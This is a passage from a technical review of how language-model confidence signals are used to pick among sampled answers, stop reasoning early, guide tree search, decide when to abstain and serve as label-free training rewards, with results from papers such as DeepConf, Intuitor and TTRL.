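Even the best source ranks the right response above a wrong one less than two times in three. Probes have the same problem. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a well-calibrated linear probe on two models answering factual questions. When comparing answers to the same question, the probe had an AUROC of 0.650 on a Qwen model and 0.637 on a Ministral model, between 0.07 and 0.24 below its pooled AUROC depending on the dataset. It did no better than counting how often each answer occurred, so picking the sample with the highest probe score worked about as well as majority voting. Most of the pooled score came from separating questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't.

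A related way to isolate selection is to test only on questions where the samples include both right and wrong answers, since the selection rule makes no difference on the others. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) does this with 32 samples. The model's own log-probabilities picked a right answer 75.7% of the time on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and 63.1% of the time on GSM8K. On Countdown, majority voting reached 75.3% and a separately trained verifier reached 96.9%, so the log-probabilities missed much of the information in the samples that could separate right answers from wrong ones.

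### What happens as N grows

Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, so its accuracy depends on how reliable the highest scores are. A larger set is more likely to contain a very high score. Suppose half of a model's samples are right and get a medium score, 49% are wrong and get a low score, and 1% are wrong and get the highest score. The chance that a set of $N$ samples contains at least one of these high-scoring errors is $1 - 0.99^N$, and whenever it does, best-of-N returns a wrong answer.

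*When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) gives an exact formula for the accuracy of best-of-N when scores take a few separate values:

$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_{s} w_s\left(Q_s^N - Q_{s-1}^N\right)$$

Here $w_s$ is the share of samples with score $s$ that are right, and $Q_s$ is the chance that a single sample scores $s$ or less. The bracketed term is the chance that the highest score among the $N$ samples is exactly $s$. In the invented model, only medium-scoring samples are right, and the formula reduces to $0.99^N - 0.49^N$.

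| N | Chance of a high-scoring error | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 90% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 92% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

Accuracy peaks at six samples and then falls toward zero, even though this signal has an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a right sample outscores 49 out of every 50 wrong ones. AUROC averages over all pairs, so rare errors with the highest scores barely lower it, but those are the errors that get selected when $N$ is large. More samples cannot hurt if the share of right answers never falls as the score rises. The high-scoring errors would have little effect on majority voting because they make up only 1% of the votes.

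A verifier that only accepts or rejects has a milder version of the problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), its false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the false-acceptance rate times the number of samples, $N$. With a 1% rate and eight samples, the loss is at most 8 points. The success rate for small sets is therefore almost what it would be if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, but for large sets it reaches a ceiling.

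Measured curves bend the same way, but much less sharply. On LiveBench-Math, most of the signals that Kang and colleagues tested stopped improving or declined after 16 samples, but self-certainty was still improving at 64. Shyamal and colleagues' trained ranker improved steadily on code up to 16 samples, but leveled off or got worse on some mathematics tasks, especially with weaker models.

The largest drop in accuracy came from a voting rule that chose the answer whose supporting samples had the highest average self-certainty. When Kang and colleagues used this rule on MATH, accuracy fell from 46.92% with 8 samples to 32.94% with 64, while taking the first readable answer gave 49%. The likely cause is that an answer given only once can have an extreme average, while the average of a common answer stays near the middle. More samples bring more one-off answers, and one of them usually has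 the highest average. Summing the scores instead of averaging them favors common answers, and it gave 63.51%.

Few of these studies test larger sets of samples. Hua and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem from the mathematics-specialized models on an older collection of AIME problems. With DeepSeek-Math-RL-7B, picking the sample with the lowest perplexity gave 3.37% accuracy, while majority voting gave 9.42%. There are no comparable results for self-certainty beyond 64 samples, so its steady rise up to that point doesn't rule out a later decline.

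Using confidence to pick the best of several answers can also break a guarantee on the error rate that held without selection. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, studied rules that accept a reasoning trace when its score passes a threshold. The threshold is set on labeled problems to keep the error rate among accepted traces below a target. The experiments covered seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, with scores that included a small classifier on token log-probabilities. When Balaji first used the same score to pick the best of 32 traces, only four combinations of model and score still accepted any traces, and in three of them the error rate among accepted traces was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target. The accuracy of the selected traces also got worse.

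Researchers know this effect from reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate an answer. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites measurements by Gao and colleagues from 2022 of how best-of-N over-optimizes a reward model as $N$ grows. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, selection can damage the calibration of reported confidence even when the verifier ranks the answers without error.

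Choosing the most confident of several answers can inflate confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose every answer has a 50% chance of being right, and its confidence is a random number spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Average confidence then matches average accuracy. But the highest of eight scores averages 0.578 and the highest of 64 averages 0.597, while the chosen answer is still right half the time. Anyone who sees only that answer and its score will therefore trust it too much.

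## Can confidence guide the search for an answer while it is being written?

Choosing among finished answers takes a lot of computation when each one contains a long chain of reasoning. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used about 401 million tokens to write 512 reasoning traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, or about 26,000 tokens per trace. Many traces go wrong long before they end. If the model's confidence drops when that happens, software can stop the trace early or steer the model toward a different next step.

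### DeepConf step by step

The online version of DeepConf scores a trace by its least confident 2,048-token window. (For shorter problems, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) uses windows of 64 tokens.) This minimum can only fall as the trace grows. Once a window drops below a cutoff, nothing the model writes later can bring the score back up, so stopping there loses only traces that a filter would have removed at the end. For each question, the procedure is:

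1. Write 16 traces in full and record the lowest window score of each.
2. Set the cutoff so that a chosen share of these traces would pass. DeepConf-low keeps the top 10%, which is one or two of the 16, and DeepConf-high keeps the top 90%.
3. Write more traces, stopping any trace whose current window falls below the cutoff.
4. After each trace, hold a confidence-weighted vote among the traces that passed. Finish when one answer has at least 95% of the total weight, or when the number of traces reaches the budget.

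Because the cutoff comes from traces on the same question, scores don't have to be comparable across questions. But some traces always pass, even on a question where all the confident ones are wrong.

The table shows accuracy with a budget of 512 traces and the tokens saved compared with a majority vote over all 512. BRUMO is another mathematics competition.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf-low | Tokens saved | DeepConf-high | Tokens saved |
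|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% | 70.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% | 93.3% | 37.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% | 97.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% | 93.0% | 32.0% |

The paper's abstract reports 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 alongside the 84.7% saving in tokens, but the two figures come from different procedures. GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% offline, where all 512 traces were written first and the answer was then chosen by a vote among the 10% with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. The run that saved 84.7% of the tokens scored 97.9%.

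DeepConf's token savings also have two causes. It cuts off weak traces, and it stops once the answers agree, whereas the baseline always writes 512 traces. Plain majority voting could use the same stopping rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off weak traces alone reduced the tokens by 30% with DeepConf-low and by only 3% with DeepConf-high. Adding the agreement rule raised the total reduction to 67% and 56%.

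### When filtering hurts

Keeping only the top 10% of traces is risky. In offline tests on 20 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised accuracy in 12, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in 8, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping 90% never changed accuracy by more than 0.73 points.

Some other scores failed more badly. When Fu and colleagues filtered traces by their average confidence, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT 2025, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 82.6% to 74.0% on AIME 2025. They attribute the losses to problems where the model is most confident in a wrong answer. On those problems, the filter removes the less confident traces that could have outvoted the wrong answer.

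Weighting the votes without filtering changed almost nothing, with average accuracy at 83.0% either way. Hua and colleagues also found little benefit in tests with Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, where weighting by DeepConf's confidence raised majority-vote accuracy only from 69.5% to 70.0%. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports only marginal changes with 128 traces, except that the 10% filter did worse. That filter left only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original experiments, so it may need many traces to work well.

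The part of the trace used for scoring also matters. Filtering by confidence over the first 10% of each trace lowered average accuracy to 81.9%, while using the last 10% raised it to 84.6%. The opening of a trace is mostly planning and restatement of the problem, so confidence there carries little information about the final answer. This limits how early any method can evaluate a trace.

### Stopping when an answer looks good enough

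Unlike DeepConf, which stops traces that look bad, other methods stop when an answer looks good. One is DEER, a 2025 rule that *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses as a baseline. DEER interrupts the reasoning at certain points and prompts the model for a trial answer. If the average probability of that answer's tokens reaches 0.95, it becomes the final answer. Otherwise the reasoning continues.

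*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applies this rule to complete traces from five models on five benchmarks. On average, 44% of the exits came at a wrong answer. Waiting for three identical trial answers in a row was worse, at 64%. These rates overstate the harm, since many of those traces would have ended in a wrong answer anyway, but they show that an answer scoring 0.95 on this scale is much less than 95% likely to be right.

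How confidence changes as a model writes may be more informative than a single reading. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which tests two 8-billion-parameter models, confidence settles early at a high level in correct traces, while incorrect traces run longer and their confidence fluctuates. Question difficulty may explain part of this difference, because hard questions tend to produce both longer traces and more errors.

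*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a threshold to whole answers. The model writes one answer at a time and stops at the first whose P(True) reaches the threshold. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Each check takes about as much computation as generating ten extra tokens.

Such a rule needs reasonably calibrated scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 89% of GSM8K questions correctly, yet its P(True) had a calibration error of 0.87. For the error to be that large, the model must have given "Yes" almost no probability even though most of its answers were right. A threshold of 0.9 would have rejected nearly all of those answers.

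Huang and colleagues correct the scale without an answer key. For each training question they sample many answers $y_i$ with scores $c_i$, and compute a target for each distinct answer $y$:

$$\text{target}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

Training moves P(True) toward this share and makes the model more likely to write its high-scoring answers. P(True) then in effect estimates agreement between answers, but can be computed from only one. Because the target measures agreement, a mistake the model makes consistently still gets a high target. On GSM8K, Qwen's calibration error fell to 0.17 and its AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.82, but the AUROC of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 0.64 to 0.56.

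Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.6% on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, with early stopping at an average of 16 samples per question, compared with 81.0% for best-of-16. Early stopping did nearly as well, at 83.4%, with confidence scores from the model before training. That makes sense, because Huang and colleagues adjusted each threshold until the rule used about 16 samples, so only the ranking of the scores mattered, not their scale. The size of the gain is doubtful because another comparison in the same paper puts best-of-16 at 84.0%. Early stopping also matches confidence-weighted voting to the decimal in eight of nine settings, which is odd for two such different rules. With small budgets, best-of-$N$ did better because the threshold had to be so low that early stopping accepted mediocre answers.

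In principle, taking the first answer that scores above a threshold is safer than taking the answer with the highest score. In the invented model from the previous section, 1% of samples were wrong but scored highest, and with 256 samples best-of-$N$ returned one of them 92% of the time. If the threshold is set to accept the medium score, which all the right answers receive, the first accepted answer is right in 50 cases out of 51, no matter how many samples are allowed.

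### Declining to answer

A threshold can also decide when a system should give no answer. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, score a right answer as 1, no answer as 0 and a wrong answer as $r$, which is 0, −1 or −20 depending on the stakes. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it has an expected score of $p + r(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{-r}{1-r}$$

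A well-calibrated model should therefore answer whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5 if the penalty for a mistake is one point, and only above about 0.95 if the penalty is 20. Unlike ranking, this use of confidence depends directly on calibration.

One study tested two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, R1-32B and s1-32B, on AIME 2024, forcing each to think for between 500 and 8,000 tokens. Confidence was the probability the model assigned to its three-digit answer. When the models had to answer every question, accuracy rose with thinking time. When they answered only if their confidence reached 0.95, longer thinking led to more answers, but the accuracy of those answers sometimes fell because the added questions were harder. Under scoring that deducted one point for a wrong answer, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores. With the threshold, R1-32B scored well above s1-32B at long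 thinking times, even though the two were about equal when they had to answer every question. Thirty problems are too few to show which threshold is best.

### Tree search

A tree search affects the content of a reasoning trace, while a stopping rule only sets when the trace ends. The model writes several candidates for the next step, the software scores them and keeps the best, and the model continues from there. The scorer is usually a process reward model, a second network trained to judge individual steps.

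Ghasemabadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Gut*, replace it with two signals that need no second network:

$$r_t = \lambda_C\, C(s_t) + \lambda_N\, N(s_t)$$

$C$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in step $s_t$, and $N$ is the share of its tokens that are new to the reasoning so far. With a budget of 32 paths, the search grows 16 separate trees. In each tree, the model writes two candidates per step and the software keeps the higher-scoring one. Each tree grows until the model gives an answer, hits a length limit or starts repeating itself. The software then takes a vote over the 16 results, weighted by confidence.

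The method does use labels beforehand. Ghasemabadi and colleagues first trained the models with GRPO on 817 problems with known answers. The reward was $1 + C^4$ for a right answer and $1 - 10C^4$ for a wrong one, where $C$ is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. This penalized confident mistakes heavily. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward was 1.66 for a right answer and −5.56 for a wrong one.

On AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 58.9% with this search and 52.2% with a majority vote over 32 samples. With the 7-billion-parameter version, the search scored 71.7% and the vote 72.2%. The search needed half as much memory for stored intermediate results. In a separate test on 500 MATH problems with 16 paths, it scored within 0.2 points of two process reward models and ran about eight times faster.

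Most of the small model's gain seems to come from the labeled training. Without it, the search scored 54.5%, and the 2.3-point lead over voting amounts to less than one AIME problem. Training on correctness alone gave 54.9%, and rewarding confidence without the penalty for wrong answers gave 54.0%.

With the total fixed at 32 paths, choosing among more candidates at each step lowered accuracy, from 58.9% with two candidates to 47.0% with four and 44.0% with eight. Ghasemabadi and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of diversity, since eight candidates leave room for only four trees. Stronger selection on an imperfect score may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

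One of their examples requires adding 263 and 186, which makes 449. At the second step, a candidate that got 459 had a confidence of 0.89, while a candidate with no error had 0.88. The search chose the wrong one by a margin of 0.01, and the model then went back and forth between the two sums for many steps before settling on 449.

### The most probable text is often bad text

Earlier work on searching by confidence already showed that the choice of what to score makes a large difference. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, took the ten most likely first tokens of a response and let the model continue each with its most likely tokens. Some continuations gave a bare answer and others worked through the problem. They chose the continuation with the largest gap between the top two token probabilities, averaged over only the tokens of the final answer. On the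 first 100 GSM8K questions, Google's PaLM 2 Large got 72% right with this method, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the continuation with the highest total probability gave 37%, which is worse than greedy decoding. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) extends the method to free-form answers by grouping those with the same meaning.

Machine translation had already produced a more extreme case. Translation systems normally use beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations token by token and keeps the most probable. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to test researchers' assumption that bad translations came from beam search missing better ones. Every added token lowers a translation's probability, so they could abandon any partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far, and still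 be certain to find the most probable translation.

On 2,169 English sentences, beam search with a beam of ten failed to find the most probable German translation 58% of the time, but it scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences.

An empty translation can score higher than a good one because a sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as tokens are added. If a good translation has 30 tokens at probability 0.8 each, its total probability is about 0.0012. An empty translation is a single end marker, so a probability of 0.002 is enough for it to score higher. Common training methods make this more likely. According to *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020), label smoothing,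 which trains a model to make less confident predictions, lowers the probability of every token in the correct translation by about five percentage points. In *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021), output functions that can assign exactly zero probability nearly eliminate the problem.

Dividing by length also removes the bias toward short output. On the subset of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne tried it, exact search rose from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, just below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. But an average favors text that is easy to predict, and in open-ended writing the easiest text to predict is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web passages and counted how many continuations ended in a loop:

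| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most likely token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

When a model repeats a phrase, each repetition makes the next one more probable, which can trap it in a loop. Human text is full of moderately surprising words, perhaps because people avoid stating the obvious. Sampling from the whole vocabulary avoids loops but picks so many unlikely tokens that the text becomes incoherent. Nucleus sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total, such as 0.95.

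### Why sampling first is safer

The most probable text can still be very rare. In the example above, the empty translation is more probable than any other single translation, so exact search finds it every time, but sampling from the model would produce it only twice in a thousand attempts.

Filtering can make such outputs more common, but only by a limited factor. If a fraction $q$ of samples has some flaw and the filter keeps a fraction $\eta$ of all samples, at most $q/\eta$ of the kept samples can have the flaw. Keeping the top 10% therefore makes the flaw at most ten times as common, for example raising it from 0.2% to 2%, and a vote among the kept samples can still give the right answer at that rate. Best-of-$N$ selection makes the flaw at most $N$ times as common.

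Tree search has a much weaker limit. Choosing the best of $M$ candidates can make a given step up to $M$ times as likely, so over $T$ steps the factor can reach $M^T$. *Guided by Gut* allows up to 200 steps with two candidates each. The resulting limit of $2^{200}$ is too large to offer practical protection, which helps explain why the method includes a novelty term and a check for repetition. In practice, the danger was small with two candidates per step, as removing the novelty term lowered accuracy only from 58.9% to 57.5%.

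The kind of task probably matters too. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) cites a finding that degeneration is worse on more open-ended tasks, while most of the newer experiments use problems with one short answer. GPT-2 and the translation models were also far weaker than current reasoning models, so their failure rates don't reliably predict how often a modern model would loop.

Sampling answers before scoring them does not fix a poor score. Average log-probability, which loops inflate, was a poor way to choose among the samples that Hua and colleagues drew from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. With the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the answer it selected was correct 36% of the time on AIME 2024, compared with 62% for DeepConf's confidence.

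## How is confidence turned into a training reward?

Training can use the same confidence signals as selection and search, which leave a model's weights unchanged. It treats a confident answer as a good one and updates the weights to make similar answers more likely.

### Older uses of entropy minimization

Using confidence as a training signal predates large language models. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed a training loss for classifiers that combined the usual error on labeled examples with the entropy of the predictions on unlabeled ones. Lowering that entropy makes the predictions more confident and moves the boundary between classes away from regions crowded with examples, which helps when examples of the same class form clusters.

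Tent, a 2020 method, adapts a trained image classifier to unfamiliar images, such as blurred photographs, without using labels. It lowers the entropy of the classifier's predictions on each incoming batch. It adjusts only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, a small part of the network, which limits how far the classifier can drift.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms have traditionally added a bonus for high entropy so that the system keeps exploring. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, justify lowering entropy instead because language models start from pretraining. A simulated robot often learns from scratch and has to explore, but a pretrained language model may already have the skills it needs, so training can concentrate on what it does most confidently.

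Between April and June 2025, several groups published methods that train language models with confidence or agreement as the only reward.

### One update in Intuitor

Intuitor puts self-certainty in the place of the reward in GRPO. In the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, on the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, one update works as follows:

1. Take 128 problems from the 7,500 in the MATH training set and sample seven responses to each.
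2. Compute the self-certainty of all 896 responses, using the model's current weights.
3. Convert the scores within each group of seven into advantages.
4. Adjust the weights with GRPO's usual objective, including the KL penalty.

The full run has 58 updates, or about one pass through the data. An invented group of seven responses, two of them right, shows how the update differs from one with an answer key:

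| Self-certainty | Answer | Advantage in Intuitor | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.0 | right | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 17.8 | wrong | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| 17.6 | wrong | 0.32 | −0.63 |
| 17.5 | wrong | 0 | −0.63 |
| 17.4 | wrong | −0.32 | −0.63 |
| 17.2 | right | −0.95 | 1.58 |
| 17.0 | wrong | −1.58 | −0.63 |

Intuitor reinforces the first correct response as strongly as a reward based on the answer key would, but it also reinforces two wrong responses and discourages the other correct one.

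Self-certainty acts here only as a weight on responses the model has already written. The update makes the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones, which raises its average confidence. It doesn't directly adjust the model's parameters to raise the scores of those same responses.

### What Intuitor achieved

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO, one that used the known answers and one that treated the most common sampled answer as correct. They also trained a version of Intuitor on 3,200 Codeforces programming problems, without test cases. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

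| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor on MATH | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Intuitor on Codeforces | 74.3 | 57.2 | 15.3 | 41.1 |

In mathematics, Intuitor achieved about three quarters of the gain that GRPO achieved with known answers. Although Intuitor had trained only on mathematics, it also raised accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 9.3% to 15.3%, while GRPO slightly lowered it.

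This advantage on LiveCodeBench seems fragile. When Zhao and colleagues weakened Intuitor's KL penalty to 0.0001 or removed it, accuracy was 9.0% and 8.1% respectively, no better than before training. On larger models, Intuitor and GRPO scored about the same, at 19.0% and 20.0% with 7 billion parameters and 30.0% and 29.6% with 14 billion. Intuitor's lead on CRUXEval was more consistent, at about four points on both larger models, and it held at every KL setting. One likely reason for the difference on code is that Intuitor's models tend to reason in prose before they write a program. In one example, the GRPO-trained model returned the template it had received, with the comment "YOUR CODE HERE" still in place.

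The paper gives the KL penalty coefficient as 0.005 in the main text but 0.0005 in the appendix. This inconsistency matters to anyone repeating the experiment because the LiveCodeBench result depends on the penalty.

Intuitor also learned faster at first. After ten updates, or 1,280 problems, it scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% for GRPO with known answers. Intuitor's scores on both benchmarks were slightly lower after the remaining 48 updates, although its LiveCodeBench accuracy kept rising after the tenth update.

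The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.7% under GRPO. Much of that gain probably came from learning to write readable answers rather than from new mathematical ability, because before training the model often answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

The original settings did not work for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues simplified the instructions in the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled about twice as many responses per problem. With these changes, Intuitor did as well as GRPO or better in mathematics:

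| Model | GSM8K before | GRPO | Intuitor | MATH500 before | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 91.7 | 92.3 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 69.1 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

The last two models come from other families and gained less under both Intuitor and GRPO. Intuitor needs a model that already has some ability at the task. It did not raise the base version of Llama-3.2-3B above near-zero accuracy on MATH, probably because that model had never learned the chat format of the prompts.

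### Rewarding low entropy

Agarwal and colleagues tested two ways to reward low entropy. EM-RL-token uses the negative sum of token entropies over the response, and EM-RL-sequence uses the log-probability of the response the model wrote. Neither reward is divided by length, so both favor short responses. For example, at an average entropy of 0.2 nats per token, EM-RL-token gives a 300-token response −60 and a 600-token response −120.

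A third method, EM-FT, uses no reinforcement learning. The model writes one response per prompt, and training adjusts the weights directly to lower the entropy at each token of that response. A short derivation shows how the three are related. The entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses equals the expected sum of token entropies, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t H(p_t)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H(p_t)\Big]$$

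Stepping against the first part of the gradient steers the model toward responses whose tokens it already predicts confidently. Stepping against the second makes it more confident in the tokens of the responses it already writes. EM-RL-token uses only the first part and EM-FT only the second, while EM-RL-sequence uses both on average.

Agarwal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on prompts without their answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 coding prompts. In the reinforcement learning runs, they sampled four responses per prompt. One of the baselines was RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

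| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of 5 math tests | Average of 2 coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 15.6 | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO, known answers | 73.0 | 23.3 | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO, known answers | 71.8 | 21.1 | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| EM-FT | 67.2 | 14.4 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | 67.2 | 21.1 | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | 70.8 | 18.9 | 42.9 | 27.0 |

In both mathematics and code, EM-RL-token came within about a point of the best method that used known answers. EM-FT got most of the gain in mathematics with about one thirteenth of the computation, but barely helped with code.

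The training may have used some labels, however. All the reinforcement learning runs stopped early based on results on a validation set. If those results were accuracies, known answers determined when training ended. That would help the method considerably, because its reward cannot show when accuracy starts to fall.

The three entropy methods also did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising its MATH-500 accuracy from 40.6% to between 41.0% and 42.2%, while RLOO with known answers raised it to 52.0%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this model's confidence is less reliable because the model is weaker at mathematics. They also tested the methods on predicting which statements a person would agree with, given other statements by that person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 65.9%, and none of the methods raised it above 66.3%.

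Their paper includes a variant, EM-INF, that requires no training. At each token it adjusts the logits in 5 to 15 small steps to lower the entropy, down to a fixed floor, and then samples as usual. On the 65 main problems in the test set of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, EM-INF raised the number that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved from three (4.6%) to seven (10.7%), one more than GPT-4o's six (9.2%). In mathematics, lowering the temperature until entropy fell by a chosen amount worked better than EM-INF on two of three models.

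RENT, another method from 2025, also rewards low token entropy. Its experiments covered Qwen and Mistral models on mathematics and science benchmarks. Low entropy near the end of a response, especially in the final answer, correlated most strongly with higher accuracy, while entropy in the early tokens had little correlation with it. Similarly, in the DeepConf experiments, filtering reasoning traces by confidence in their last tenth worked better than filtering by confidence in their first tenth.

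Entropy minimization can work with very little data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) builds on a finding that RLVR with a single problem can match training on thousands. A later paper on the method, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from one unlabeled prompt and about ten gradient steps. The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model they had pretrained from scratch on data with the benchmark material removed, so memorized test questions are unlikely to explain the gains.

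### Rewarding the probability of a whole response

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, start from the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical:

$$F = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$$

$F$ reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same response. The method, called RLSC, raises $F$ by minimizing

$$-\sum_y \big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\big)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

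over sampled responses. Each response is weighted by its probability under a frozen copy of the model, plus a small constant $\alpha$, such as 0.1, which makes training more stable.

Li and colleagues present this as the principle behind majority voting, but voting compares final answers, while $F$ compares entire texts. Two long solutions with the same answer almost never match word for word.

In practice, only very short responses get noticeably more weight than others. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token has a probability of $e^{-30}$, or about $10^{-13}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its weight is 0.1 to a dozen decimal places, the same as that of nearly every other long response. A 10-token response with the same average has a probability of 0.37 and a weight of 0.47. This fits the observation by Li and colleagues that responses became shorter after training,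 though they did not measure the change.

With equal weights, the method is the same as fine-tuning the model on its own samples. Those samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, so training on them could still sharpen the model if the loss used probabilities at a temperature of 1. But the published pseudocode uses the same temperature for both sampling and the loss, in which case the equally weighted updates would cancel out on average. So it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewarding confidence.

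Li and colleagues report large improvements after training for only 10 or 20 steps on AIME 2024, with 16 responses per question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, a set of university-level problems. On AIME 2024, the same questions it had trained on, it rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or four more problems out of 30. The gain on GSM8K was only two points, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version got 3.4 points worse on GPQA. The low starting scores should be interpreted with caution, because Li and colleagues say the original model "often fails to function properly" under their evaluation.

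### Rewarding agreement

*TTRL: Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on agreement among the model's answers rather than on token probabilities. For each question, the model writes 64 responses, software extracts the final answers, and the most common answer becomes the label. A response gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. To save computation, the GRPO update uses only 32 of the 64 responses. TTRL recomputes the labels throughout training, so they can improve as the model does.

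*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses a softer version called EMPO, which lowers semantic entropy by rewarding each response according to the share of samples with the same meaning. The paper reports that EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

The six answers used earlier to compare voting rules show how the two rewards differ. The right answer is 15, but 18 is the most common.

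| Answer | Samples | TTRL reward | TTRL advantage | Share of samples | Advantage from share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.17 | −1.79 |
| 15 (right) | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 18 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Both rewards train the model toward the wrong answer. TTRL discourages 12 and 15 equally, while the softer reward discourages the right one less because more samples gave it.

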